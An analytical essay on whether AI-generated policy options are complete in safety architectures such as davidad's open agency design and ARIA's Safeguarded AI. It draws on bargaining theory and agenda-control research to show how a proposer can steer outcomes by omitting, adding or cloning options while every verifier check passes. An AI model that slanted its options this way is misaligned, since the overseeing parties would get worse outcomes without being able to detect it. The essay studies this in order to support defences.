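# Completeness of AI-generated policy options when several parties must choose

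## The pipeline and what completeness means

Some proposed designs for safe AI split a decision into three jobs. One component proposes policies, meaning plans or control programs that an AI system could carry out. A verifier checks each policy against a safety specification. A bargaining rule then chooses one policy on behalf of parties who want different things. Completeness concerns the first job, specifically whether the proposed policies include the ones that the parties would have wanted to choose from. The rule can only choose from the policies it receives, so if the first component leaves out the policy that would have suited the parties best, they will get a worse one even if the verifier is sound, the rule is fair and every check passes.

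The *proposer* is the search algorithm, language model or people that generate the policies. Everything the proposer generates forms the *candidate set*. The *verified set* contains the candidates that the verifier has shown to meet the safety specification. The *menu* is the set from which the parties or the bargaining rule choose, and it is often a shortened version of the verified set.

### Generate, verify, select

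davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a blog post of 2022, described an early and fairly full version of this pipeline. (davidad is the online name of David Dalrymple, who later turned the idea into a publicly funded research programme.) The plan starts before any policy exists. AI services help people build a formal model of the world, and other services help stakeholders write down what they want in the language of that model. An agenda-setting system helps the stakeholders' representatives agree on which principles and intended outcomes are open to negotiation at all. The world model is really a large class of models, so a guarantee has to hold in the worst of them.

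Policies then come from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn reward. This training takes place inside the world model, under various weightings of the formal preferences. Weightings that favour different stakeholders reward different behaviour, so the training runs can produce different policies. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 explanation that davidad proofread, Kolly and Segerie add that pretrained language models would supply the first rough ideas for this search.

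Part of the verification happens during training. A simulator finds ways the current policy could fail and returns them to the learning algorithm as hard cases. A model checker, a program that proves properties of a system from a formal description of it, establishes bounds on the policy's performance and safety. A bargaining solver then calculates each policy's value to each stakeholder and selects a Pareto-optimal one, meaning that no alternative is better for one stakeholder without being worse for another. Finally, the stakeholders review reports on the chosen policy and on where the world is heading without it. They decide whether to deploy the policy, either by weighted majority vote or by another procedure that a weighted majority prefers.

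Options can go missing at several points in this pipeline. The weightings cover only wishes that someone has put on the agenda and formalised. A finite number of training runs yields a finite number of policies. The review, as davidad describes it, compares one policy with the status quo, so a stakeholder who sees the policy win learns nothing about a third option that no training run produced. The solver has only a sample of policies, which may or may not be a good one, though in the annex to Kolly and Segerie davidad speaks of bargaining "over the Pareto frontier of multi-objective RL policies", as though the whole frontier were available.

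### What remains of the plan

In March 2024 davidad added a note to the 2022 post calling it largely outdated and pointing readers to *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), his thesis for a £59 million programme of the same name at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). He still considers the programme an open agency architecture. The thesis centres on a "gatekeeper", a workflow that lets an AI system act only once a proof shows that the system meets its specification. Bargaining remains part of the thesis, as a task for social scientists, who would suggest bargaining solutions for machine learning with several objectives and help make go/no-go decisions on deployment.

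ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (October 2024), came closer to the original pipeline. Its example problems included frameworks for exploring the Pareto frontier with offline multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains for several goals at once from stored data, and for finding a policy that implements the bargaining solution "in a reasonable number of iterations". That limit is sensible engineering, but it means the search will stop before it has covered the whole frontier, and the call sets no standard for how much it must cover first. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on the resulting awards lists six teams, one of which is working on how to aggregate safety preferences using social choice theory.

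ARIA then cancelled the machine-learning area, which would have trained the policies. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected frontier models to acquire many of the needed capabilities by default. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's current programme thesis of May 2026, keeps the formal models, the specifications, the proofs and the phrase "quantitative bargaining solutions". But the bargaining now serves to aggregate stakeholders' preferences about acceptable risks and safety specifications, including when information about those preferences is partial. The thesis drops the request to explore a frontier of policies, and bargaining is now meant to help settle what the verifier should check rather than to choose among policies.

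So the full pipeline remains a design. In a later review of *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, one of the two authors regretted that after two years he knew of no publicly available prototype. Because the programme no longer includes policy training, users have to bring their own frontier model to propose policies and work out for themselves what it leaves out.

### The frontier and three bargaining rules

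The solver compares policies using an *outcome vector* for each, which lists the utility that the policy gives each party. One policy dominates another if it gives every party at least as much utility and at least one party more. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of feasible policies that no other feasible policy dominates. Switching from one of these to any other feasible policy can't help one party without hurting another.

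The *disagreement point* is the utility each party gets if they agree on nothing. A party's gain from a policy is its utility under that policy minus its utility at the disagreement point. The *ideal point* is the vector of the highest utilities each party could get from any available policy. Usually no single policy gives every party its highest utility.

Three rules recur in the literature on bargaining. On a finite set, and among options that leave no party below its disagreement utility, they work as follows:

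- The Nash rule, after the mathematician John Nash, chooses the option with the largest product of the parties' gains.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, after Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, divides each party's gain by that party's best available gain and chooses the option whose smallest share is largest.
- The egalitarian rule chooses the option whose smallest gain is largest, in plain units of utility.

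The last two rules need a tie-break on a finite set. Outcomes of (67, 67) and (67, 70) have the same smallest gain, so unless a designer adds that the larger second number wins, the rule may choose a dominated policy.

Suppose two parties have disagreement point (0, 0), so their gains equal their utilities. The full frontier consists of five policies, all of which meet the safety specification. The parties do not accept lotteries, so they must pick one policy outright. The ideal point is (100, 125), which combines the first party's utility under policy a with the second party's under policy e.

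| Policy | Outcome vector | Product of gains (Nash) | Smallest share of best gain (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | Smallest gain (egalitarian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (100, 10) | 1,000 | 0.08 | 10 |
| b | (80, 55) | 4,400 | 0.44 | 55 |
| c | (67, 67) | **4,489** | **0.536** | **67** |
| d | (50, 80) | 4,000 | 0.50 | 50 |
| e | (10, 125) | 1,250 | 0.10 | 10 |

All three rules choose c. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, c gives the first party 67/100 of its best gain and the second 67/125, and the smaller of these shares, 0.536, exceeds policy d's smaller share, 0.50. The agreement is not very solid, since c leads b by only 2 per cent on the Nash product and the Kalai–Smorodinsky runner-up is d rather than b.

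In this example, c is on the frontier only because lotteries are banned. If the parties could run b with probability 0.82 and e with probability 0.18, their expected utilities would be 67.4 and 67.6, slightly better for both than c. davidad's solver does randomise, using a public source of random numbers that anyone can check. Randomising suits a search by weightings because, as Diffractor explains in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, it makes every point on the frontier the maximum of some collective utility function that gives each party a certain weight. Without lotteries this is no longer true. No weighted sum makes c the best option, so a search by weightings alone misses it. Parties may still have good reason to refuse a lottery, since the deployment happens only once and the first party would have an 18 per cent chance of ending up with 10.

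The utilities themselves are also open to question. If we halve the second party's utilities, c becomes (67, 33.5) and d becomes (50, 40), though the policies haven't changed. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules still choose c, because every product halves and every share stays the same, but the egalitarian rule switches to d. Anyone who uses the egalitarian rule therefore has to defend the claim that one unit means the same to both parties. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* raises a more basic problem, which is that in some settings, including human–AI interaction, a mediator has no access to the parties' utilities or no way to compare them. The paper's algorithm needs only the direction in which each party would most like to move. With only those directions, nobody can fill in the table above, and any test of completeness that relies on outcome vectors lacks the data it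 needs.

### Three meanings of "complete"

People who call a set of options complete may mean any of three things, and what they would have to prove depends on which one they mean.

They may mean that *every frontier policy is present*, which in the example requires all five. This is the most demanding standard, and most AI systems can't meet it, because a policy encoded in a neural network has endless slight variants, many with practically the same outcome, and no finite list can include them all. The standard can be met when the options come from a short closed list, such as five possible sites for a reservoir, because someone can check that each one is included.

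They may mean that *the set approaches every frontier outcome within a stated error*, which is called coverage. If the error is ε, then for every frontier policy y, the set must contain some policy x that gives each party at least its utility under y minus ε. The set {a, b, d, e} meets this standard with ε = 12, because b gives the second party 12 less than c does and gives the first party more. If d is removed as well, the error rises to 25, because b is then the nearest substitute for d and gives the second party 25 less. The claim is meaningful only when ε is stated, because almost any set passes with a large enough ε. Coverage also compares policies only by their utilities. If the elicited utilities don't reflect how much the parties care about reversibility, x may count as a substitute for y and still be much harder to reverse.

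Or they may mean that *the option the rule would have chosen from the full frontier is present*. Here that option is c, so a set containing only c is complete in this sense, even though it covers the frontier badly, leaving the second party 58 short of what e would give. The set {a, b, d, e} covers the frontier within 12 but lacks c, which all three rules would have chosen. So neither good coverage nor the presence of the rule's choice implies the other. For the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, even including c may not be enough, because the ideal point depends on the extremes. With e missing, the rule chooses b even though c is present.

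Which standard to aim for depends on how settled the rest of the procedure is. If the parties have fixed the rule, the disagreement point and the units for good, then for the outcome it is enough that the set contains the option the rule would choose. But a set that meets this standard can fail it when one of those changes. After the change of units above, for example, a set built around c no longer contains the egalitarian rule's choice. Coverage holds up better when the parties change the rule, and it gives them a range of options to look at, which matters if they are to accept the result. For most builders, the standard worth stating is probably coverage with an honestly reported error, along with a separate check that the set contains the rule's choice.

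All of these standards depend on which parties are counted. Kolly and Segerie ask who the stakeholders would be (countries, religions, companies, future generations?) and how much weight each would have, and they count the question among the plan's main difficulties. Who is included can change whether a set is complete. Suppose a sixth policy, f, has outcome (60, 60). Policy c dominates it, so a set without f loses nothing. But if a third party gets 20 from c and 90 from f, and no other policy gives that party as much as 90, then f belongs on the frontier, and a set without it that was complete for two parties is incomplete for three.

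### Why a verified set can still have holes

A safety proof in this tradition is a *certificate*: a piece of evidence that a small, trusted program can check, even if an untrusted AI system found it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on the programme's theory teams describes certificates as checkable arguments that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies its specification. Dalrymple gives the typical form. If some condition holds of the system's state at one time, then the probability of some later condition lies within certain bounds. Written out for a policy x, a safety certificate amounts to this:

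*For every starting condition in a given family, the probability that x leads to harm is at most p.*

The strength of the guarantee lies in the words "for every". Testing can only sample starting conditions, and a proof covers the whole family. But the policy x stays fixed throughout. Compare the coverage claim:

*For every feasible policy y, the set contains some x that gives each party at least its utility under y minus ε.*

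Here "for every" ranges over policies, including those that nobody has written down. Certificates for individual policies, however many there are, cannot establish a claim about all of them. If c is removed from the example, the certificates for a, b, d and e remain true, and the verifier reports four passes out of four. Even the exhaustive search in davidad's plan, which uses a certified algorithm to look for failures, searches for ways one given policy could fail, not for other policies that might have been better.

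A pass also does not show that a policy is a reasonable compromise. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, davidad proposes specifying the absence of a catastrophe, plus perhaps a few bounded tasks such as supplying clean water, because human values as a whole are too hard to write down. That is a defensible choice for a safety specification, but it means that policies as lopsided as a and e, which each give one party 10, can pass as easily as c.

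Formal methods could in principle prove something about options nobody has listed. If someone proved that no policy in a given class can give the two parties gains whose product exceeds 4,489, then c would be a Nash choice for the whole class, and nobody would need to list the rest. The proof would have to put an upper limit on that product for every policy in the class, including those no search has reached. It would hold only under the world model used, and a policy outside the class could still beat c.

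## How control over the options gives control over the result

Whoever proposes the options can largely determine the result, even when the rule for choosing among them is fair. Political scientists and economists call this *agenda control*. They have studied it mainly in committees and referendums, where one person or body, the *agenda setter*, decides what goes to a vote. They usually assume that the setter wants a particular result. An AI proposer may have no aims and still produce a slanted list, which affects the result in the same way.

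### One proposal against the status quo

In the simplest case, voters can only accept or reject a single proposal. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a body such as a school board that proposes a budget to the voters of its district. If they reject it, a fallback set by law takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. The board prefers more spending to less, so it proposes the largest budget that will pass.

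Suppose spending can lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and each voter prefers budgets closer to their ideal. The median voter's ideal is 50, the status quo is 30 and the setter wants 100. A proposal of 100 fails because it is 50 away from the median voter's ideal, while the status quo is only 20 away. A proposal of 70 is also 20 away, so the median voter is indifferent, which the model counts as a yes. Everyone with a higher ideal votes yes too, and the setter gets 70. A budget of 50 would have beaten either 30 or 70 in a head-to-head vote, but the setter didn't propose it.

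The setter gets more when the status quo is worse for the voters. They approve 100 if the status quo is 0, 90 if it is 10, and only 55 if it is 45. From 50 upwards, no increase can pass. Romer and Rosenthal apply this to a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the voters will pay for a new one. If it is bad enough, they approve a bridge so expensive that every voter would have preferred a cheaper one. Agenda control can therefore leave all the voters worse off, as well as favouring some over others.

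In 1978, Romer and Rosenthal proposed testing this model in Oregon, where school districts needed a referendum to spend above a limit tied to their 1916 tax base. The model predicts that districts with a low 1916 base, and so a bad fallback, would spend more, other things being equal. They were still preparing the test, so their paper doesn't confirm the prediction. In *The Setter Model* (2012), Rosenthal wrote that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Its predictions depend on the setter's preferences, the voters' preferences, the rules, how far ahead voters look and what each participant knows.

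davidad's final review, in which stakeholders compare one policy with the status quo, has the same shape. In bargaining, the disagreement point does the work of the fallback. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), both parties gain from every policy in the earlier table, so a proposer who offers only e gets e, and the first party gets 10. If the disagreement point were (45, 50), the first party would refuse e, the second would refuse a, and only b, c and d would remain. A better fallback limits steering even when nobody detects it. Romer and Rosenthal reach a similar and rather odd-sounding conclusion: most voters may be better off if the setter can levy some tax without asking them, because the setter can then no longer threaten them with nothing.

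### A sequence of proposals

A setter who can make several proposals in a row may do much better. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved a theorem about majority voting over policies that differ in two or more respects, such as the size of a budget and how to divide it. Each policy is a point in a space, and each voter prefers points closer to their own ideal point. If every policy would lose a majority vote to some other policy, then a chain of proposals leads from any policy to any other, and each proposal in the chain wins a majority against the one before it.

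An unbeaten policy is rare. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) explains why for two dimensions and an odd number of voters. A median line has no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. A policy is unbeaten only if every median line passes through it, which is unlikely. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) relaxes the assumption about distance. It requires only that each voter's preferences be continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Under these conditions, a setter can reach virtually any policy, including one that is worse for every voter than some alternative.

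*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) uses an example with four policies to show how control over the options gives control over the result. The status quo is z, and the agenda setter has no vote.

| | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Voter 1 | z, w, x, y |
| Voter 2 | x, y, z, w |
| Voter 3 | y, z, w, x |
| Setter | w, x, y, z |

The group starts with policy z. The setter first proposes y, which voters 2 and 3 prefer to z, then x, which voters 1 and 2 prefer to y, and finally w, which voters 1 and 3 prefer to x. The group ends with w, the setter's favourite, although all three voters prefer z to w.

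McKelvey's result holds only if voters judge each vote as if it were the last and the setter knows their preferences. Feld and his co-authors add that voters must be willing to vote for a proposal they only barely prefer. The chain of proposals may also be impractically long. The closer the median lines come to meeting at one point, the longer and more erratic the chain that leads away from the centre, while moving towards the centre stays easy. If the procedure puts the status quo to the vote last, the setter can do no better than choose the policy they like best among those that beat it, just as with a single proposal.

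In 1984 Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed that voters who look ahead limit the power of a setter who must announce the whole agenda in advance. In the four-policy example, the setter can then get x at best. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) showed that the setter's influence grows again, even with strategic voters, once the agenda may take any form that common parliamentary practice allows. Ali and his co-authors gave further reason to doubt that looking ahead protects voters. In their model the voters foresee everything, and the setter chooses each proposal after seeing the previous vote and can't commit to future proposals.

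With three rounds the setter still gets w. In the last round, the setter proposes whatever it likes best among the policies that a majority prefers to the current one. That is y if the current policy is z, x if it is y, and w if it is x. The first vote is between y and z. If y passes, the remaining two rounds lead to x and then w. If y fails, they lead to y and then x. The first vote therefore decides whether the final policy is w or x, and voters 1 and 3 prefer w, so y passes. Voter 1 is right to vote for y, its least favourite policy, over z, its favourite. It can't keep z, since voters 2 and 3 would abandon it in the last round.

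This result depends on *manipulability*, which means that for every policy other than the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority strictly prefer. When this condition holds and there are enough rounds, Ali and colleagues prove that the setter gets its favourite in every equilibrium, whatever the status quo. For a finite list, one round fewer than the number of policies is enough. When the condition fails, there are some status quos from which the setter never gets its favourite. A finite list may or may not meet the condition, but in the standard model with distances it almost always holds in three or more dimensions. A setter deciding one or two issues can therefore gain by bundling in another, even a settled one. Adding side payments also makes a problem manipulable under any voting rule that gives nobody a veto, though in equilibrium the setter never pays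 anyone.

If each of the three voters could veto any change, z would survive, because no other policy in the example is better for all of them. The bargaining rules similarly protect each party from falling below the disagreement point, but a weighted majority vote on deployment, which davidad allows, does not. A deadline doesn't protect the parties either. Ali and his co-authors find that setters prefer a moderate, fixed number of rounds to a single round or an endless process, because endless reconsideration weakens the setters.

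All this is theory, and it assumes voters who reason very well. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, started from a real decision by a large flying club they belonged to, which had to choose a fleet of aircraft by majority vote at one meeting. Preliminary discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, members had strong opinions, and the two had an opportunity to shape the agenda. In the procedure they studied, the group votes between sets of options, keeps the winning set and divides it again. They modeled each person as following one of several decision rules with some probability, then ran experiments, which indicated that the club's decision could not be dismissed as an accident.

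A small example shows how such divisions can steer a group. Four voters rank three options p, q, r; three rank them q, p, r; and two rank them r, q, p. Suppose everyone votes for the set that contains their favourite. If the first vote is between q and the pair p and r, the pair wins by 6 to 3, and p then beats r by 7 to 2. Yet q would have beaten p by 5 to 4 and r by 7 to 2 in direct votes. All three options were available from the start, so a complete list isn't enough if someone else decides how the group works through it. Plott and Levine claimed control only "within a range of circumstances" and said that nobody yet knew where the range ends.

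### Leaving out, adding and copying

When the parties apply a rule to all the options at once, a proposer can influence the result in three ways: by leaving options out, adding options, or filling the list with near-copies. How well each one works depends on the rule.

A proposer can influence the result under almost any rule, including the Nash rule, by leaving options out. Suppose the designers require, as a safeguard, that a and e always appear on the menu, so that each party sees the best it could get. The proposer then controls only whether b, c and d appear.

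| Policies left out | Menu | Nash choice | Outcome vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | a, b, c, d, e | c | (67, 67) |
| c | a, b, d, e | b | (80, 55) |
| b and c | a, d, e | d | (50, 80) |
| b, c and d | a, e | e | (10, 125) |

So the proposer can get b, c or d just by deleting policies, and even e if it is willing to send a menu of two. A proposer that favours the first party can raise that party from 67 to 80 by dropping only one policy.

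Computer scientists who study elections call this *control by deleting candidates*, and the opposite move *control by adding candidates*. They ask how hard it is, given everyone's rankings, to find the deletions or additions that make a chosen candidate win. For some voting rules the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. That difficulty does little to protect a menu of policy options, because twenty options have about a million subsets and an ordinary computer can try them all. Under the Nash rule, the proposer can make an option win without any search, by deleting every option with a larger product of gains. This takes one deletion for b, two for d, three for e and four for a.

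Under the Nash rule, with the disagreement point fixed, adding an option changes the result only if the new option itself has the largest product, so a decoy can't help another option win. If c is on the menu, no feasible addition can displace it, because c has the largest product on the whole frontier. Bargaining theorists build this resistance to decoys into the rule as an axiom. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule lacks it, since a new extreme option can move the ideal point.

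Many voting rules lack it too. Suppose five of nine delegates prefer a tram and four prefer a bus line. Under plurality voting, where the option with the most first choices wins, a proposer that favours the bus can add a second, nearly identical tram route. If the tram's supporters split 3 to 2 between the routes, the bus wins with four votes. The Borda count gives an option one point for each option that a voter ranks below it. Under this rule, the proposer can win by adding a slightly worse bus line that every delegate ranks just behind the original. The original bus line then gets 13 points, the tram 10 and the worse bus line 4.

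Options that every voter ranks next to one another are *clones*. A rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether one of the clones wins or, if none does, which other option wins. Both tricks fail under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first choices and transfers those votes to each voter's next remaining choice. The second tram route goes out first, its two votes go to the original route, and the tram wins by 5 to 4. The inferior bus line has no first choices, so it goes out first without affecting the result.

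Independence of clones doesn't protect against additions that aren't clones. Suppose five voters prefer the tram to the bus and four prefer the bus to the tram, and the proposer adds a cycle lane. Three of the tram's supporters rank the cycle lane first, then the tram, then the bus. The other two rank the tram first, then the bus, then the cycle lane. The bus's four supporters rank the bus first, then the tram, then the cycle lane. The tram now has the fewest first choices and is eliminated, its two votes pass to the bus, and the bus beats the cycle lane by 6 to 3. Without the cycle lane, the tram would have beaten the bus by 5 to 4.

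Under the Nash rule, adding exact copies of an option does not change which policy wins. A copy of b has the same product as b and still loses to c, while a copy of c ties with c, and it makes no difference which of the two is chosen. Slightly worse copies have smaller products, so they lose as well. This holds only if the rule is applied to the whole list. Suppose the proposer submits a, c, d, e and 100 copies of b, and five of these 104 candidates are picked at random to form the menu before the rule is applied. The menu then contains c only about 5 per cent of the time, and b wins the rest of the time. Removing exact duplicates solves this version of the problem, but when policies differ in a few details and barely in their outcomes, someone has to judge which ones count as the same policy.

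The parties may also supply options themselves, which gives them reasons to hold some back. Voting theorists call this problem *strategic candidacy*, in which candidates consider how their presence would affect the result when deciding whether to stand. The delegates who want the cycle lane prefer the tram to the bus, so they do better by withdrawing the cycle lane, even though it would have lost anyway. Under the Nash rule, withdrawing a losing option doesn't change the result, but withdrawing the winner can benefit a party. If only the first party has thought of the compromise c, it can get 80 from b instead of 67 by not suggesting c.

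### Telling steering from slant

Omitting policies has the same effect whether or not the proposer intends it. As the first section showed, a search by weightings alone cannot find c when lotteries are banned. It can't find d either, because a mixture of b and e that gives the first party 50 would give the second party 85, while d gives the second party only 80. An honest search of this kind returns a, b and e, and the Nash rule chooses b. A proposer that had found all five policies and wanted b to win could drop c and d and send the same menu. Parties who see only the menu, the certificates and the result can't tell which happened.

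Control over the options gives a proposer control over the result even when the proposer is sincere. Romer and Rosenthal note that a school superintendent who asks for a large budget may honestly believe that the community needs it. Lupia (1992) models referendums in which voters are unsure what the proposer wants and know the status quo better than the proposal. Two features of the model might help them: costly access to the ballot and credible endorsements. Voters can learn from the cost because someone who pays a lot to propose a change probably expects to gain a lot from it. A language model can produce a thousand policies for very little money, so the parties learn almost nothing from the fact that it proposed one. Endorsements might still help if they come from someone the parties trust who has looked at the options left off the list.

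Access to records helps more. If the parties can rerun the search and c turns up, someone or something removed it after the original search. If c doesn't turn up, they can rule out later deletion, but the search may still have been designed to miss it. A pattern that favours the same party over many decisions doesn't settle whether the cause is deliberate, since a consistent slant can be an accident of design. The remedy depends on the cause, because a wider search fixes an accidental gap but does little good if the proposer deletes what it finds. Whatever the cause, the second party gets 55 where it could have had 67.

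Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that AI systems already in use shape the set of options before anyone chooses, by ranking and formatting them so that some futures look reachable and others are harder to see. On this account, people can have plenty of options and still lack a meaningful choice. The argument is philosophical and mainly concerns choices about lives and careers, and Ji doesn't measure how often the effect occurs. The paper opens with a different failure, in which a chatbot led a security guard in Guangdong to expect a publishing contract, with an advance of 100,000 yuan, that did not exist. Checking each option could catch an invented contract but not reveal a real opportunity that the chatbot never mentioned.

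*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) observes that a small number of decision-makers now make many of the important choices in AI development. It proposes using methods from social choice theory to give stakeholders a share in these choices at each stage, from whether to build a system at all to its data and training objectives. Applied to a proposer, this would give the parties some say over how it searches for options, which is where a slant like the missing c begins. But the problem of who controls the options remains, because the framework models stakeholders as having preferences over a set of possible decisions, and someone has to draw up that set.

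### Do expertise and efficiency justify it?

There are good reasons to let someone control the agenda. The flying club could not have debated hundreds of thousands of fleets in one evening. *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977) notes that groups often narrow the options first, through a committee, a chairman or common consent, and then choose among those that remain. Romer and Rosenthal, who are critical of monopoly setters, grant that controlled agendas seem to minimise the time and effort needed to decide. Controlled agendas also always produce a decision, whereas open majority voting may cycle among the options without settling on one. A proposer may also know more than the parties about which policies are worth considering.

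The argument from decisiveness doesn't apply to the Nash rule, because a finite list of products always has a largest one, or a tie for largest, so there are no cycles for a setter to break. The argument from cost applies in part. Once a policy has an outcome vector, comparing one more product takes almost no computation, but verifying the policy and finding out what it is worth to each party can take a lot of work, and people can read only so many options. These limits justify some shortening of the list, but not letting one proposer alone decide what to remove. The bridge example shows that sole control can harm every voter by more than it saves them.

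Expertise justifies some omissions much better than others. An expert can remove a policy that fails the safety specification, or one that another policy on the list dominates, without changing the Nash choice among acceptable policies. If leaving out c changes the choice, the expert needs a reason to reject c that its outcome vector and certificate don't reflect. For example, if c relies on a supplier that is about to close, the expert can tell the parties, who can then correct the utilities or the specification and run the rule again with c on the list. If c is worse than it looked, the rule will no longer choose it, and the parties will know why. If the expert can't name anything that would change the numbers, the claim of expertise gives the parties no reason to accept b in place of c.

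## How much a missing option changes each bargaining rule

The effect of a missing option depends on the rule used to choose among the remaining ones. Under the Nash and egalitarian rules, with a fixed disagreement point, a missing option changes the result only if it would have won. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, losing an option that would not have won can also change the result, and the party that liked that option most ends up worse off.

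### Two axioms

Bargaining theorists usually list properties that a good rule should have, called axioms, and then prove that only one rule has them all. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules differ in a single axiom, which is the one that matters when options are missing.

Nash's rule resists decoys because it satisfies his axiom of *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which also applies to deletions. If a rule that satisfies the axiom chooses x from some set, it must still choose x after other options are removed, as long as x remains and the disagreement point stays the same. The egalitarian rule also satisfies the axiom, because it too scores each option by that option's own gains. A builder who uses either rule can therefore ignore missing options unless the winner is among them, a case the axiom doesn't cover.

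Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different list of four axioms also determines a unique rule for two parties. They replaced independence with *monotonicity*. In its usual restricted form, this axiom requires that no party end up with less when the set of options grows while the disagreement point and the ideal point stay the same. Equivalently, no party may gain when options are removed and those two points stay the same.

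The condition on the ideal point leaves a large gap, because the axiom does not apply when the missing option was some party's best. The same condition appears in Alvin Roth's weaker form of independence, which the survey *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems* (Xu and Yoshihara, 2020) presents alongside Nash's. Under Roth's version, removing losing options does not change the outcome as long as the ideal point stays the same. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule satisfies this version but not Nash's. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) uses Roth's version to extend the rule to any number of parties. If two options tie on the smallest share, Imai's rule compares the next smallest, and so on, which gives a finite menu the kind of tie-break it needs.

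*WPO, COV and IIA bargaining solutions* leaves little room for another rule that avoids these trade-offs. A rule for finite sets must choose among the options with the largest Nash product, possibly with some parties weighted more heavily than others, if it satisfies Nash's independence, doesn't depend on the units of utility and never picks an option when another is better for everyone. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule avoids this restriction because it doesn't satisfy full independence, and the egalitarian rule avoids it because it depends on units. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, treats all three rules as ways of reducing a frontier of returns to one choice, and concludes that a designer who chooses among them is choosing an axiom.

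### Removing one policy at a time

The table shows what each rule chooses from the earlier five-policy example when policies are missing. The disagreement point stays at (0, 0), and the ideal point is calculated from the remaining policies.

| Missing | Ideal point | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (100, 125) | c | c | c |
| a | (80, 125) | c | **d** | c |
| b | (100, 125) | c | c | c |
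| c | (100, 125) | **b** | **d** | **b** |
| d | (100, 125) | c | c | c |
| e | (100, 80) | c | **b** | c |
| a and e | (80, 80) | c | c | c |

Policy e gives the first party only 10, and no rule would have chosen it. But removing e cuts the second party's best available gain from 125 to 80, so its gain of 67 under c is now 84 per cent of its best instead of 54 per cent. The first party now has the smaller share under c, at 67 per cent. The smallest share under b is slightly higher, at 69 per cent, so the choice moves from c to b and the second party's gain drops from 67 to 55. Removing a has the same effect on the first party, whose gain drops from 67 to 50.

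This holds beyond the example. If an option that was best for only one party is missing, that party's share rises under every remaining option while everyone else's shares stay the same, so any resulting switch can only benefit another party. Ties aside, a party therefore never gains under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule when its own best option is missing, and it may lose a lot. When a and e are both missing, the two distortions happen to cancel and the rule selects c again. A search that covers one end of the frontier thoroughly and the other poorly may therefore do more harm than one that is equally narrow at both ends.

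Finding a policy close to the extreme one may not be enough either. Suppose the search misses policy a but finds a similar policy that gives the first party 93 instead of 100. Policy d now gives the first party 50/93 of its best gain, or 0.538, which just beats c's smallest share of 0.536. A 7 per cent error in an option that nobody would choose therefore reduces the first party's gain by a quarter.

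The builder can partly solve this problem by calculating the ideal point from every acceptable verified policy before anyone shortens the list, then keeping that point fixed. With the ideal point fixed at (100, 125), c still wins when e is dropped from the menu. This doesn't help if the search never found e, and it doesn't stop a party from deliberately adding an extreme option to move the ideal point in its favor.

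The Nash and egalitarian rules can lose their immunity too, if the disagreement point comes from the candidates. *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization* (Binois, Picheny and colleagues, 2019) uses bargaining to settle conflicts between engineering objectives, such as a neural network's accuracy and its speed. Objectives have no fallback of their own, so a standard substitute is the *nadir point*, the worst value that each objective takes on the frontier. In the example the nadir is (10, 10), and both rules still choose c when gains are measured from there. Removing a moves the nadir to (10, 55), and both rules switch to d. Removing e moves it to (50, 10), and both switch to b. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule made the same shifts above. A builder who wants the protection of Nash's axiom needs a disagreement point from outside the search, such as what the parties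 would get without a deal.

### Menus without lotteries

Most of the classical theory assumes that the set of possible outcomes is *convex*, meaning that any mixture of two available outcomes is also available. Lotteries make this true. Conley and Wilkie (1989), in *The Bargaining Problem Without Convexity*, object that people leave the table with outcomes, not "with lotteries in their pockets". They imagine two free people who toss a fair coin to decide which of them becomes the other's slave. Each might prefer the gamble to staying free, and the deal is equal beforehand, but few would call the resulting society egalitarian. Without a binding contract, the loser will also refuse to honour the bet.

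The Nash rule still has an axiomatic justification when the parties choose from a finite list of whole policies. Mariotti (1998), in *Nash bargaining theory when the number of alternatives can be finite*, gives several sets of axioms that only the Nash rule satisfies on collections of problems that include finite ones or contain nothing else. In another paper, Mariotti drops independence of irrelevant alternatives, which he calls controversial, and derives the Nash rule from a weak principle of distributive justice and independence from units. Someone who rejects that independence-of-alternatives axiom may therefore still have reason to accept the rule.

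In their textbook form, the egalitarian rule requires exactly equal gains and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule requires exactly equal shares. A finite list may contain no such option, so this example uses the "largest smallest" versions of both rules. Nagahisa and Tanaka supply axioms for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule that allow finite sets, including Roth's weaker independence and an adapted form of monotonicity.

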